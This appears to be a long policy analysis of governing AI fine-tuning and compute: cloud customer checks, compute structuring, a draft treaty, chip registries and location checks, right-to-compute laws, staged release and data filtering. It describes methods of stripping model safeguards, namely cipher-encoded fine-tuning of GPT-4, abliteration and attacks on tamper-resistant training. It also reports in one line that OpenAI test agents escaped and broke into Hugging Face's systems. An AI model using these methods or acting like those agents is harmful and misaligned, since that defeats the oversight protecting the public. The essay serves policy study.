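Egan and Heim suggested initially setting the limit at the amount of computation used to train GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million. Only a handful of models would have reached that level in 2023. Cloud companies would add up each customer's chip-hours, with warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the limit, and stop serving anyone who reached it without passing the checks. Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases because most customers use either far less computing power or far more.

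They left small developers out on purpose. They acknowledged that some specialised models already raised concerns about biochemical weapons or cyberattacks without needing much computation. But they argued that a limit low enough to catch every such model would produce too much information to be useful and would burden the whole industry. They suggested combining their scheme with light identity checks on all cloud customers, and only those checks would reach a small developer.

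### What a provider can see

A cloud company's billing records show who pays, which chips the customer rents and for how long. From these, the company can calculate an upper limit on the customer's computation. At its theoretical peak, an H100 performs about 3.6 × 10^18 operations an hour, so a run of 10^26 FLOP needs at least 28 million chip-hours, and in practice about 70 million.

The customer's order also specifies how the chips are connected. Thousands of chips with very fast links between them suggest training. Training a model and running a finished one can both keep many chips busy, and Egan and Heim hoped that patterns in network traffic might eventually help to tell them apart.

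To learn more, the company would have to inspect the customer's code, data or model. It usually promises in its contracts not to do this, and some companies offer "confidential computing", which is designed to make it technically impossible for them to see a customer's data. A company can ask customers what they are training, but it has few ways to check their answers.

Here is how a frontier run compares with a fine-tuning job on one rented machine:

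| | Frontier run | Fine-tuning job |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 32,000 H100s for three months | 8 H100s for a day |
| Chip-hours | 70 million | 192 |
| Training FLOP | 10^26 | 2.8 × 10^20 |
| Cost at $3 a chip-hour | $210 million | $576 |
| Usual way to order | Negotiation with sales staff | On demand |

The fine-tuning customer's chip-hours look ordinary. A business that runs a customer-service chatbot on one eight-chip machine uses the same number, 192, every day. Over a year, it uses 70,000 chip-hours, as many as a training run of 10^23 FLOP, without training anything.

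Suppose a cloud company rents out 100,000 chips and a tenth of them are running jobs of this size. That makes 1,250 jobs a day, or about 456,000 a year. If each customer runs ten jobs a year, the company has to check about 45,600 customers. If one in 10,000 of them plans a crime, there are four or five criminals to find, and a check that wrongly flags 1% of honest customers would produce about 456 false alarms. The numbers are invented, but real checks would face the same difficulty, because a company can learn very little from a name and a credit card about what someone intends to train.

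### The American proposal of 2024

In January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, proposed customer checks for American cloud companies in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). Every company would have needed an identity programme to collect each new customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and internet addresses. The company would then have verified the identity of foreign customers, and of anyone who controlled a foreign customer's business or owned at least 25% of it. It would have kept the records for two years after the customer last used or closed the account.

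Companies would also have had to report a foreign customer's training run when they knew, or had good reason to believe, that the customer could train a large model capable of helping with cyberattacks. The report would have identified the customer and disclosed that the run existed. Commerce planned to define "large" separately and update the definition as technology changed. Until it set that definition, President Biden's executive order used 10^26 FLOP, along with a minimum size for the computing cluster.

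The proposal also covered foreign resellers, businesses abroad that rent American computing power and sell it on. A reseller would have had to run its own identity programme and pass reports of large training runs to its American supplier. If evidence showed that a reseller was not checking identities, the supplier would have had 30 days to end the relationship.

These duties would have missed most small developers. A hobbyist in Ohio would have given a name and an email address, which nobody would have had to check. One in France would have had to prove their identity, but their fine-tuning job would have been far too small to report. The identity checks and reporting applied only to foreigners because the proposal was based on two executive orders that relied on emergency powers against foreign threats. This limit also gave foreign criminals a reason to pose as Americans. The Bureau of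 Industry and Security asked the public whether the information companies collected would be enough to distinguish foreign customers from American ones.

Industry worried about the reporting duty because cloud companies cannot see what their customers train. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (i2Coalition), a trade group, argued in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) that a company should be able to rely on the customer's own statement about the model. This would protect companies from blame for what they could not know but would do little to expose a customer who lied.

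Commerce does not appear to have finalised the proposal or formally withdrawn it. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, listed it as not enacted in a version based on a March 2025 copy. By then, President Trump had revoked Biden's order, the basis for the training reports and the checks on resellers. The identity programmes were based on an order Trump signed in January 2021, so a new version of them would not need Biden's order.

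### Customer checks that come with the chips

The United States has since added customer checks to its chip export rules. In January 2026, it began reviewing applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the exporter must describe how the buyer will screen its own customers and list any intended remote users based in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or owned by companies based there. A buyer that rents out the chips must not give model weights trained on them to users the application did not name, unless the bureau agrees.

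Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) found that the US administration was applying customer checks much like those in an earlier plan for worldwide chip controls, country by country or deal by deal.

Renting out chips across a border was harder to control. In January 2026, the bureau did not treat cloud services as exports, and the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to let it regulate remote access, according to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) describes a softer bill, introduced in June, that would let cloud companies voluntarily report to the Commerce Department any suspected misuse by foreign adversaries.

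In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule controlling the chips themselves. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the aim was to stop customers from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect on 19 November and requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo, or owned by companies based there.

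This rule gives data centres a strong reason to find out where their customers' parent companies are based, but that has little to do with what the customers are training. An American or European hobbyist can still rent eight chips and remove a model's refusals. Even for a small Chinese start-up, a day on one machine seems unlikely to count as "significant".

### Splitting a job to avoid the checks

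A developer can avoid a reporting duty by splitting a training job among providers or accounts so that no part is large enough to trigger it. This is called compute structuring. If ten cloud companies each handle a tenth of a 10^26 FLOP run, each sees only 10^25 FLOP. The developer can use the companies at the same time, with training methods that need little communication between them, or one after another, by saving the partly trained weights and continuing elsewhere.

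The term "structuring" comes from banking. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, so some customers began splitting large sums into smaller deposits. Congress made structuring itself a crime, and a law on computing power could do the same.

If a developer splits a training job across several cloud companies and uses each only once, no company can detect the split from its own records. Egan and Heim therefore want companies to share information about large customers. One obstacle is American competition law, which restricts what rivals may tell one another, though the authorities said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise concerns. Another obstacle is privacy, but a technique called private set intersection could help by letting two companies find the customers on both their lists without revealing the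 rest. It works only if the customer gives both companies matching details, so a developer who sets up a separate shell company for each provider might avoid a match unless the providers can identify the real owner.

Sharing records makes most sense for frontier runs, where there are few customers and each part of a split job is still large. A small developer doesn't need to split a job that is already far below the limit. If a government lowered the limit to 192 chip-hours, four friends could rent 48 chip-hours each, or one person could do the work more slowly on a gaming computer. When volunteers pool their own machines, there may be no cloud company to keep records.

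### What bank checks cost and achieve

Banks have checked their customers for decades, so their spending gives some idea of what similar checks might cost cloud companies. According to Egan and Heim, American financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on compliance with rules against financial crime in 2022, and institutions worldwide spent $274.1 billion. The US government's costs are small by comparison. The president's budget for 2024 included $229 million for the Treasury unit that enforces the rules and analyses the reports that institutions file.

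Banks filed few reports from 1972 to 1985 because regulators did not enforce the reporting rules. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, reporting rose sharply, but customers also tried harder to avoid being reported. The number of reports is therefore a poor measure of success.

The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize or freeze about 0.2% of the criminal money laundered through the financial system. This figure understates the benefit of the checks, which may also deter some crimes and give investigators records that help solve others, but it is still very low given how much the checks cost.

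Checks on frontier training should work better. They would involve at most a few dozen customers, each spending tens of millions of dollars, so investigating every one carefully would be affordable.

The comparison with banks holds less well for small developers. A bank sees the amount of each payment and where it goes, while a cloud company sees little beyond the rental. A money launderer also has to keep using banks, which gives the banks repeated chances to notice something odd. Someone who fine-tunes a model can rent a machine once, download the new weights to a private disk and close the account before anyone asks questions.

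Basic identity records could still help the police after a crime. The 2024 proposal was partly a response to foreign hackers who rented servers, attacked American targets and quickly moved to new accounts. If investigators find that an attack came from a rented machine, a verified name gives them a lead. They would find it much harder to trace the machine where somebody had fine-tuned a model used in the attack months earlier. A careful criminal could also use a stolen identity, and some commenters on an early version of the proposal thought serious attackers would easily evade the checks.

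### Privacy, small providers and customers who leave

The strength of the privacy objection depends heavily on how large a customer must be before a government requires checks. Egan and Heim can fairly reply that their scheme uses billing records and ordinary company details, and applies only to very large customers. That reply fails if everyone is checked, because cloud companies would hold identity records for huge numbers of people who had done nothing suspicious, and a single data breach could expose them. In its 2024 proposal, Commerce tried to reduce this danger by requiring companies to store the records securely and restrict who could see them.

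Checks also cost small providers proportionally more. Commerce's lower estimates put the cost of reading the rule and designing an identity programme at about $11,200 per company. Updates, certification and checks on 100 new accounts would add about $10,500 a year. These sums would be negligible for a large cloud company but could matter to a business with a few dozen machines. Commerce proposed letting American resellers use their supplier's identity programme, and exempting companies with good enough security practices.

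Checking each new account would take about 20 minutes and cost $39. If the company passed that cost on, it would add more than a third to the price for a customer who rents a machine once for a $100 fine-tuning job, but a negligible amount to the price of a frontier run.

Customers may also move to countries without such rules. Several commenters warned Commerce that American companies would lose foreign business if the department used its proposed powers to restrict accounts. Egan and Heim agree that a country acting alone could drive away customers who value privacy, and they want the United States to persuade its allies to adopt the same checks. They add that American companies own most of the world's largest data centres and that the United States could threaten to withhold chips from countries that refuse.

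This answer is fairly convincing for frontier training. In 2023, an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres had more than 10 megawatts of capacity, enough for a large training run, and only a minority of them had the right chips. A machine with eight H100s needs a thousandth of that power. Small developers could find one in almost any country, so checks on small developers would work only if nearly every country agreed to them.

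### Fine-tuning services see the training data

Some companies sell fine-tuning as a service, in which the customer uploads examples and the company trains the model with its own software. OpenAI and others offer this for some of their closed models, and several hosting companies offer it for open-weight models. Unlike companies that only rent out chips, these companies handle the training data and can check it before training begins.

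Screening the data would take relatively little computation, because a model needs only a third as much to read a token as to train on it. Checking all the data once would add about a third to the computation if the screening model were as large as the one being trained, and about 3% if it were one-tenth the size. The service could also test the finished model with harmful requests before handing it over, which would catch some cases where harmless-looking data had weakened the safeguards.

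A determined customer can get past these checks. Halawi and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service in 2024 to teach GPT-4 to read and write in a secret code, then trained it on harmful requests and answers written in that code, so no single example looked dangerous. The model followed harmful instructions in this code 99% of the time, but it passed ordinary safety tests because those were in plain English. Screening is also difficult when material has both good and bad uses. Examples of how to exploit software flaws might come from a criminal or from a company that tests its clients' security, so it would help to know who the customer is.

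The 2024 proposal might not have covered fine-tuning services. It applied to products that let customers run software they choose, and a customer who only uploads examples to a fine-tuning service is not choosing the software. A future rule could cover these services explicitly and require identity checks for customers who want to train on sensitive material, such as working exploits or dangerous biology.

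Such a rule would be most useful for closed models, because outsiders who want to fine-tune one have to use its maker's service or a partner's. For open-weight models, it would mainly stop people who lack the skill to do the training themselves, because anyone else could avoid the screening by renting bare chips. AI agents that can run the whole process are making that skill less necessary.

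## Could rules on owning chips reach small groups?

No cloud company can check on developers who own their chips. A government could try to regulate the hardware by registering who has advanced chips, limiting how many chips can be privately held, or requiring manufacturers to build controls into them. The strictest detailed proposal would cover a group with about half a million dollars' worth of chips but would leave almost all fine-tuning unaffected.

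### A draft treaty with low limits

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead other countries in halting progress towards superintelligence, which the paper defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable, but acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty.

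The draft would ban any new training run above 10^24 FLOP and any further training of an existing model above 10^23. A run above 10^22 FLOP would need approval. The developer would have to disclose all its code and data, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

The hardware rule would apply to any cluster that is faster than 16 H100 chips or has more than their combined memory of 1,280 gigabytes. Owners would have to keep such a cluster in a declared facility, where inspectors could monitor its use. They would still own the chips and could use them remotely, but they might have to move a small cluster into a larger data centre. Governments would have 120 days to find existing clusters and bring them under monitoring.

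Scher and colleagues would rather limit models by ability, but they accept computation as a stand-in. Nobody knows how much computation is dangerous, so they set the ban's threshold slightly below the amount used for strong models in mid-2025, in case better methods make smaller amounts dangerous.

Scher and colleagues chose the hardware limit to match their limit on training compute. At an optimistic speed, 16 H100s take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so training a banned model on a private cluster would be impractically slow. The limit on fine-tuning would be easier to break, because the same cluster would reach 10^23 FLOP in about ten weeks. A lower hardware limit would be harder to enforce. They think governments could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips but might struggle to find clusters of fewer than 100. Even so, they acknowledge that the limit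 might have to fall to eight.

### Whom would the limits affect?

Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025. At the $25,000 per chip that Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, uses, the chips alone would cost $400,000, before servers and networking. Very few individuals own that much hardware. The limits on training would affect more people, because they also apply to rented chips:

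| Project | Training FLOP | Under the draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| $100 fine-tuning job | 1.9 × 10^19 | No approval needed |
| nanochat | 4 × 10^19 | No approval needed |
| 100,000 practice attempts with GLM-5.3 | 3 × 10^21 | No approval needed |
| Evo | 1.3 × 10^22 | Approval needed |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10^23 | Approval needed |
| Trinity Large | 1.3 × 10^24 | Banned |
| Evo 2 | 2.2 × 10^24 | Banned without an exemption |

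The treaty would therefore restrict a university laboratory that trains a biological model from scratch more than a hobbyist who removes a model's refusals. Unlike the hobbyist, the laboratory would need an exemption, which it might get because the draft allows them for medical technology and other uses that officials consider safe. Even a million practice attempts of the kind that improved GLM-5.3's hacking skills would need approval but would not be banned.

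This fits the treaty's purpose of preventing superintelligence. Scher and colleagues accept that governments cannot stop people from using open-weight models already in circulation and aim only to prevent large modifications.

The draft would also restrict research into better ways of training general-purpose models. Its definition of training methods includes post-training but excludes techniques such as prompting, which leave the weights unchanged. An academic team with a few chips could therefore be allowed to fine-tune a model but not to develop a much better way of doing so.

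### Why the hardware limit might have to fall

The research restrictions are meant to keep the hardware limit from going out of date. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. To keep the same control over what people could train in private, a limit of 16 H100s would have to fall just as fast:

- after one year: 16 ÷ 3 ≈ 5.3 H100s
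- after two years: 16 ÷ 9 ≈ 1.8 H100s
- after three years: 16 ÷ 27 ≈ 0.6 H100s

Someone with a few good gaming cards could reach the last figure. If methods improved by only 1.7 times a year, the limit after three years would be about 3.3 H100s, still less than half of a standard eight-chip machine. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers and think such monitoring would be morally undesirable even if it were possible, so they would restrict research to avoid the need for it.

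The draft can cover consumer graphics cards when people pool them, because it treats chips as one cluster if they are "networked to perform workloads together", wherever they are. Most machines in the pool that trained Pluralis-8B used such cards, but the pool was about as fast as 40 H100s, so it would have exceeded the limit and volunteers could not have kept taking part from home. Each participant in the Covenant run needed at least eight B200 chips, together about as fast as 18 H100s, so each would have exceeded the limit alone.

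A government would struggle to enforce this rule against volunteers. Under the draft, countries would make reasonable efforts to monitor sales of more than one H100's worth of computing power. An ordinary gaming card has less computing power than that, so its sale would usually go unrecorded.

### Registers and controls built into chips

A chip registry would require owners to report when they acquire, transfer or scrap a chip. This is easiest for new data-centre chips, because so few companies make them. A government could use the registry to see who has a chip but not what they are training on it. It would rely on honest reporting unless officials could check where the chips were.

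A location check based on signal delay could help. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip returns an answer that only its secret key could produce. The server measures how long this takes. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets an upper limit on the distance:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in an optical fibre. If the answer comes back over fibre in 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. An owner can delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away but cannot make it seem closer unless someone has extracted the key. Several servers can narrow the area. Each extra millisecond of ordinary network delay adds 100 kilometres of uncertainty, so the method is better at showing that a chip has left the country than at finding the house it is in.

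Other proposals would limit what a chip can do. With offline licensing, a chip would stop working unless its owner regularly renewed a licence. Another control would let a chip exchange data at high speed only with an approved set of other chips. An on-chip meter would count operations and could stop the chip when the count reached a limit. One design would scatter 10,000 security blocks across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together, the blocks would use about half a per cent of an H100's 80 billion transistors.

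Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 mechanisms for governing AI through hardware on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Cloud companies' billing records are usable now, as is power monitoring for finding large sites. Software that recognises AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic was right 95% of the time in tests. But nobody has systematically tested it against people who disguise their work, so Ansari considers it ready only where data centres cooperate.

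On-chip meters still need research and development. H100s already have counters that record operations, but these were designed for finding faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against someone trying to cheat. Ansari cites an estimate that developing a secure meter would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to contain one. If work began now, that would be mid-2032 at the earliest. By then, more companies and countries may be making chips, which would make it harder to get every maker to include meters.

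The methods that are ready now work best on large sites and cloud companies, while those for monitoring what a privately owned machine is doing need years of work. Even a perfect meter of chip use would not help much with small projects, because it could not distinguish removing a model's safeguards from harmless training, such as teaching the model Welsh.

Chips already in use are a further problem. Rahman points out that many lack the built-in software needed to add location checks or licensing, so the gap will last until their owners replace them. Scher and colleagues are more optimistic, and think engineers could adapt existing chips within one to two years if governments were already tracking them. But they note that owners could refuse to install the update. Inspectors could handle refusals in a declared data centre, but probably not in millions of homes.

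### How well could governments catch evasion?

Rahman, who also works at MIRI, found that registration limits alone would not stop a determined, well-funded developer from training a model above the legal thresholds. The finding comes from a simulation that extrapolates from much smaller experiments, so its cost estimates are uncertain, but Rahman considers the general conclusion robust. The paper then rates possible countermeasures by how well they would work against groups other than states and how much they would burden everyone else:

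| Countermeasure | Effect on non-state groups | Burden on others | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Very low | Yes |
| Limit on a cluster's memory | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Caps on internet bandwidth | High | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Medium | No |

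Rahman considers bandwidth caps infeasible. To impose them, a government would have to slow ordinary people's connections far below current speeds. Monitoring traffic is less intrusive but reveals little, because encryption hides the content and a developer can disguise the pattern.

Whistleblowers are promising because a large secret project needs many people to buy, install and maintain its machines, and any of them could report it. Rahman suggests copying the US securities regulator, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty. When Rahman's paper came out in May 2026, the US Senate had already passed a bill that would offer similar rewards for reporting illegal chip exports.

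Under memory limits, a developer could still evade the rules but would need more machines and staff, giving investigators more chances to notice.

All of this works much better against large projects than small ones. One person with a legal eight-chip machine has no employees to inform on them and makes no purchases big enough to attract financial investigators. Fine-tuning a model at home also wouldn't break the draft treaty's rules. Catching harmful fine-tuning would therefore take different rules and much more intrusive checks.

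### The right to compute

Civil-liberty critics fear intrusive checks. They see a computer as private property and a tool for expression, and argue that the state should have to justify any limit on its lawful use. In *Jake Morabito Testimony in New Hampshire*, Morabito writes that a "right to compute" law moves the burden of proof from the citizen to the government. He works for the American Legislative Exchange Council, which promotes a model law of this kind to state legislators.

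The first such law, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), protects the private ownership and lawful use of "computational resources", which include hardware, software, algorithms and machine learning. Any restriction that infringes on citizens' rights to property and free expression must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. The interest must be of the highest order, and the government must have no less restrictive way to achieve it.

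The Act lists four examples of such interests:

- making sure that critical infrastructure controlled by AI has a risk management policy;
- dealing with fraud and deception;
- protecting people, especially minors, from those who knowingly distribute harmful deepfakes;
- preventing nuisances from data centres.

Montana could therefore still punish someone who knowingly spreads sexual deepfakes. A state rule requiring hobbyists to register their graphics cards would be much harder to defend. The list of interests is open-ended, so the state could argue that preventing cyberattacks also qualifies. But it would have to show that a register was necessary and that a narrower measure would not be enough. A register that missed most harmful fine-tuning would probably fail that test.

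The Act is a weaker obstacle to national or international rules. It binds only state and local government and does not override federal law, so Congress could still create a chip registry or put a treaty into effect. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could even take private chips for public use under the Constitution, if it paid fair compensation.

So far, the dispute in Montana has been mostly about data centres. Local officials complain that the Act limits the public's power to regulate unpopular development (Vanderby, 2026, *How MT's Right to Compute Act stymies data center regulation*). In October 2026, the city of Missoula tightened its zoning rules for data centres, and by 9 November a local company, CubCloud AI, had sued. The company believes the rules violate the Act (Fairbanks, 2026, *Missoula AI company sues city over data center restrictions*). The case could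 show how strictly courts will apply the test, though zoning for a commercial building is quite different from a rule about a computer at home.

Montana appears to be the only state with a full right-to-compute act as of December 2026. Arizona passed a narrower law in 2025 that stops local governments from restricting an individual's use of computing power at home, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*. The law was aimed mainly at cryptocurrency mining but also covers AI, and because it applies to home use, it protects hobbyists more directly than data-centre owners. New Hampshire's House passed a bill similar to Montana's in March 2026, but the Senate sent it for further study in May and it did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)*. Legislators in Ohio and South Dakota have considered similar bills, and one in Idaho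 failed in committee, according to Gizmodo's *Right to compute laws are spreading across the US*.

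## What can model releasers, hosting sites and criminal law do?

Limits on chips and cloud computing do not affect most fine-tuning, so the remaining options involve the model itself and the people who distribute it. The company that trains a model has far more control over it than anyone else, but gives up nearly all of that control by publishing the weights. Hosting sites can then make modified versions harder to find, and prosecutors can pursue people who build tools for clearly criminal purposes. Both struggle with general-purpose models, which have legitimate uses as well as harmful ones.

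### What Z.ai's delay bought

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. Meanwhile, Axios reported, it let selected security partners use the model in controlled environments. Paying customers could also use it on Z.ai's servers, where the company could watch for abuse. Blanco dates the release of the weights to 25 August, three days early. Z.ai created its Hugging Face repository for the model that day, but a company can prepare a repository in private, so the weights may have become public a little later.

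The delay helped mainly by giving software makers a head start. Z.ai said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, in software that included the Linux kernel. It also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs with a GLM model. Repairing 2,400 flaws in 14 days would mean fixing more than 170 a day. Some of that work may have started before the announcement, but two weeks is still a short time, and users aren't protected until they install the repairs.

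Stronger refusals helped for even less time, because other developers published versions without the refusals within days of the release. Z.ai acknowledged in its announcement that it could not control what people did with the weights once they were public.

OpenAI and Anthropic set no such deadline. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that both require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting flaws. Three days after Z.ai's announcement, Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, which competes with Z.ai, warned that open-weight models with leading cyber skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Registration does not remove every danger, since OpenAI's own test agents had recently escaped and broken into Hugging Face's systems.

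*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes a more flexible kind of staged release. The developer first gives partial access, watches for unexpected uses, and then decides whether to change the safeguards or the release plan. This is most useful if the developer is willing to cancel the release. Z.ai announced its release date in advance, which helped defenders plan but put pressure on the company to release the model regardless of what its tests found.

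The effect of one company's caution also depends on its rivals. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Z.ai's delay postponed public access to a new level of skill at building exploits, because no other open-weight model was as good at it. The delay would have achieved nothing if a competitor had released an equally capable model that week.

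### Whom does the licence bind?

Reports differ on the licence for GLM-5.3, probably because Z.ai released related models under different terms. GLM-5.2 and the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash have the MIT licence, a standard text that lets anyone use, change and sell the work. The full GLM-5.3 has its own licence. Blanco read it and found that it follows the MIT text almost word for word and explicitly allows people to fine-tune the model and produce new versions.

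Z.ai added one condition for companies that sell access to the model or sell fine-tuning of it. If such a company and its affiliates have revenue above $10 billion in any 12 months, the company must pass a Z.ai security review before any commercial use. Z.ai decides what the review involves. The condition does not apply to companies that build the model into a particular product or only pass requests on to another host.

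This licence therefore doesn't stop a small developer from removing the model's refusals. It covers the largest cloud companies, which are easy to identify and already have security staff, but not small or underground hosting firms. It also doesn't cover Flash, which users had downloaded 441,348 times by 2 September, compared with 94,403 for the full model.

A stricter licence would probably have made little difference to criminals, because someone willing to risk prison for hacking is unlikely to fear a licence dispute. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Chinese military researchers used Meta's Llama models even though the licence prohibited it. To enforce a licence, the owner has to discover the breach, identify the user and sue in a court with power over that person. Someone who runs a model at home leaves little evidence.

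Licences are more effective with people who publish under their own names. An investor may refuse to fund a start-up that breaches one, and a model's owner can ask a hosting site to remove a version that breaks the terms. Courts have not settled whether copyright protects model weights, so such a request might fail if the uploader contested it. Z.ai has little basis for making one because its licence allows modified versions.

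Hugging Face also lets publishers require users to accept conditions before downloading a model. Z.ai did not turn this on for GLM-5.3, but the publisher of at least one version with the refusals removed did.

### Can safeguards survive modification?

A developer can try to build safeguards that are hard to remove. In tamper-resistant training, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusts the original weights so that the attack fails. The aim is to minimise:

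L_useful(θ) − λ × L_harmful(A(θ))

Here θ is the model's weights and A(θ) is the weights after the simulated attack. L_useful measures the original model's errors on ordinary tasks, and L_harmful measures the attacked model's errors on harmful ones. Because L_harmful is subtracted, training favors weights that still perform badly on harmful tasks after the attack. The developer chooses λ to set how much ordinary ability to give up for this protection.

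Tamper-resistant training can fail if an attacker uses a method the developer did not simulate or trains the model for longer. Hossain and colleagues broke all five tamper-resistant models they tested. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make the work too burdensome for most attackers.

Filtering the training data, as the makers of Evo 2 did, has shown more promise. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered out text related to biological threats, then trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models strongly resisted hostile fine-tuning on such text for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models protected by earlier methods applied after pre-training could withstand. The filtering caused no measurable loss of ability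 in unrelated subjects.

The hostile fine-tuning took little computation:

6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^8) ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP

That is about nine hours on one H100, or less than $30 at late-2026 prices. A determined group could easily afford to train for much longer. It might have more trouble collecting the text, since 300 million tokens is well over a thousand books' worth on one specialised subject.

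The protection also failed when O'Brien and colleagues put the missing hazardous information in the prompt or let the model find it with a search tool. Filtering removes knowledge but not the ability to read and reason, so it would hinder a novice who does not know what to look for more than an expert who already has the right papers.

### What developers still don't know about filtering

Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems in five areas: choosing training data, making models resist tampering, testing models against tampering, releasing them in stages, and tracing where modified versions go. On data, they ask which dangers filtering can prevent, whether it works at larger scale and in other languages, and how abilities arise from the data that remains.

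Evidence is mixed on which dangers filtering can prevent. Removing a whole field of science or engineering seems to give lasting protection, but removing a narrow scientific topic, or examples of bad behaviour such as toxic language, does not. Wallace and colleagues found that OpenAI's filtering had little effect on gpt-oss. Developers rarely publish how much they filtered or how, so it is hard to explain why one attempt worked and another failed.

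Filtering is difficult at scale because filters make mistakes. Suppose a collection has 100 million documents and one in 1,000 is hazardous. A filter that catches 99% of the hazardous documents still misses 1,000. If it also removes 2% of the harmless ones, it discards about two million harmless documents, roughly 20 for every hazardous one it catches. These numbers are invented, but O'Brien and colleagues' filter did remove many harmless documents. A larger model may also learn more from the few hazardous documents that remain.

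Filtering training data takes little extra computation. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model. If the same share held for the first GLM-5 model, whose pre-training would cost over $20 million to repeat, filtering would add around $200,000. The greater risk is that the developer finds out after an expensive run that the filter did not work, and might then have to start again.

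A model may also work out dangerous facts from harmless ones, since language models can combine information scattered across their training data. Nobody can yet predict when this will happen.

Filtering pre-training data looks least promising for limiting hacking ability. Casper and colleagues leave open whether a developer can limit an ability that is closely tied to a useful one, and their example is offensive hacking and defensive security. When Z.ai rewarded GLM-5.3 for finding security flaws, which defenders also need to do, the model's skill at exploiting them grew more than the company intended. This happened after pre-training, so filtering the pre-training data might not have prevented it.

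### What can governments ask of releasers and their customers?

Governments have mostly asked companies to take these precautions voluntarily. According to the Combating Terrorism Center, President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 told American agencies to set up a voluntary review of models before release and a classified test of their cyber abilities. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is also voluntary. Özcan and colleagues explain that because nobody can monitor an open-weight model after release, the code encourages developers to add safeguards beforehand, document them clearly and warn companies that build on the model about the risks.

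Özcan and colleagues want developers to release a model more widely only after showing that they can manage its risks. Developers could still share a more dangerous model with a restricted group. This seems like the right principle, but a country can impose it only on companies it has power over. Many of the best open-weight models come from China, and a Chinese company such as Z.ai could still publish its weights if the US government objected.

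American officials have more power over the companies that use those models. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on the spread of Chinese open-weight models in American business. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026) says the chairs named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as users. Companies like the models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and good at the work. The chairs consider the models' spread a security risk and warn that removing them later would take years. They recommend keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and developing American open models as an alternative.

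A procurement rule would affect start-ups that have built products on Qwen or GLM and hope to sell to the government, but not hobbyists or criminals. Good American replacements would reduce dependence on China, but people could remove the safeguards from those models just as easily, so the recommendations do little about misuse.

### What a hosting site can remove

Most people find modified models through Hugging Face, which gives the site some influence after a release. In July 2026, it hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", according to Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026). Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) counted over 6,000 abliterated models in May, up from about 600 in 2024. Both counts rely on labels, so they include small models that would be of little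 help to a criminal.

The number grew partly because abliteration is easy. Andy Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that a small part of a model's internal activity can determine whether it refuses. When the model reads a harmful request, its internal signals shift in a particular direction. Abliteration edits the weights so that the signals can no longer shift that way, and the model mostly stops refusing. Nobody has to write examples of harmful answers, and free software can make the edits.

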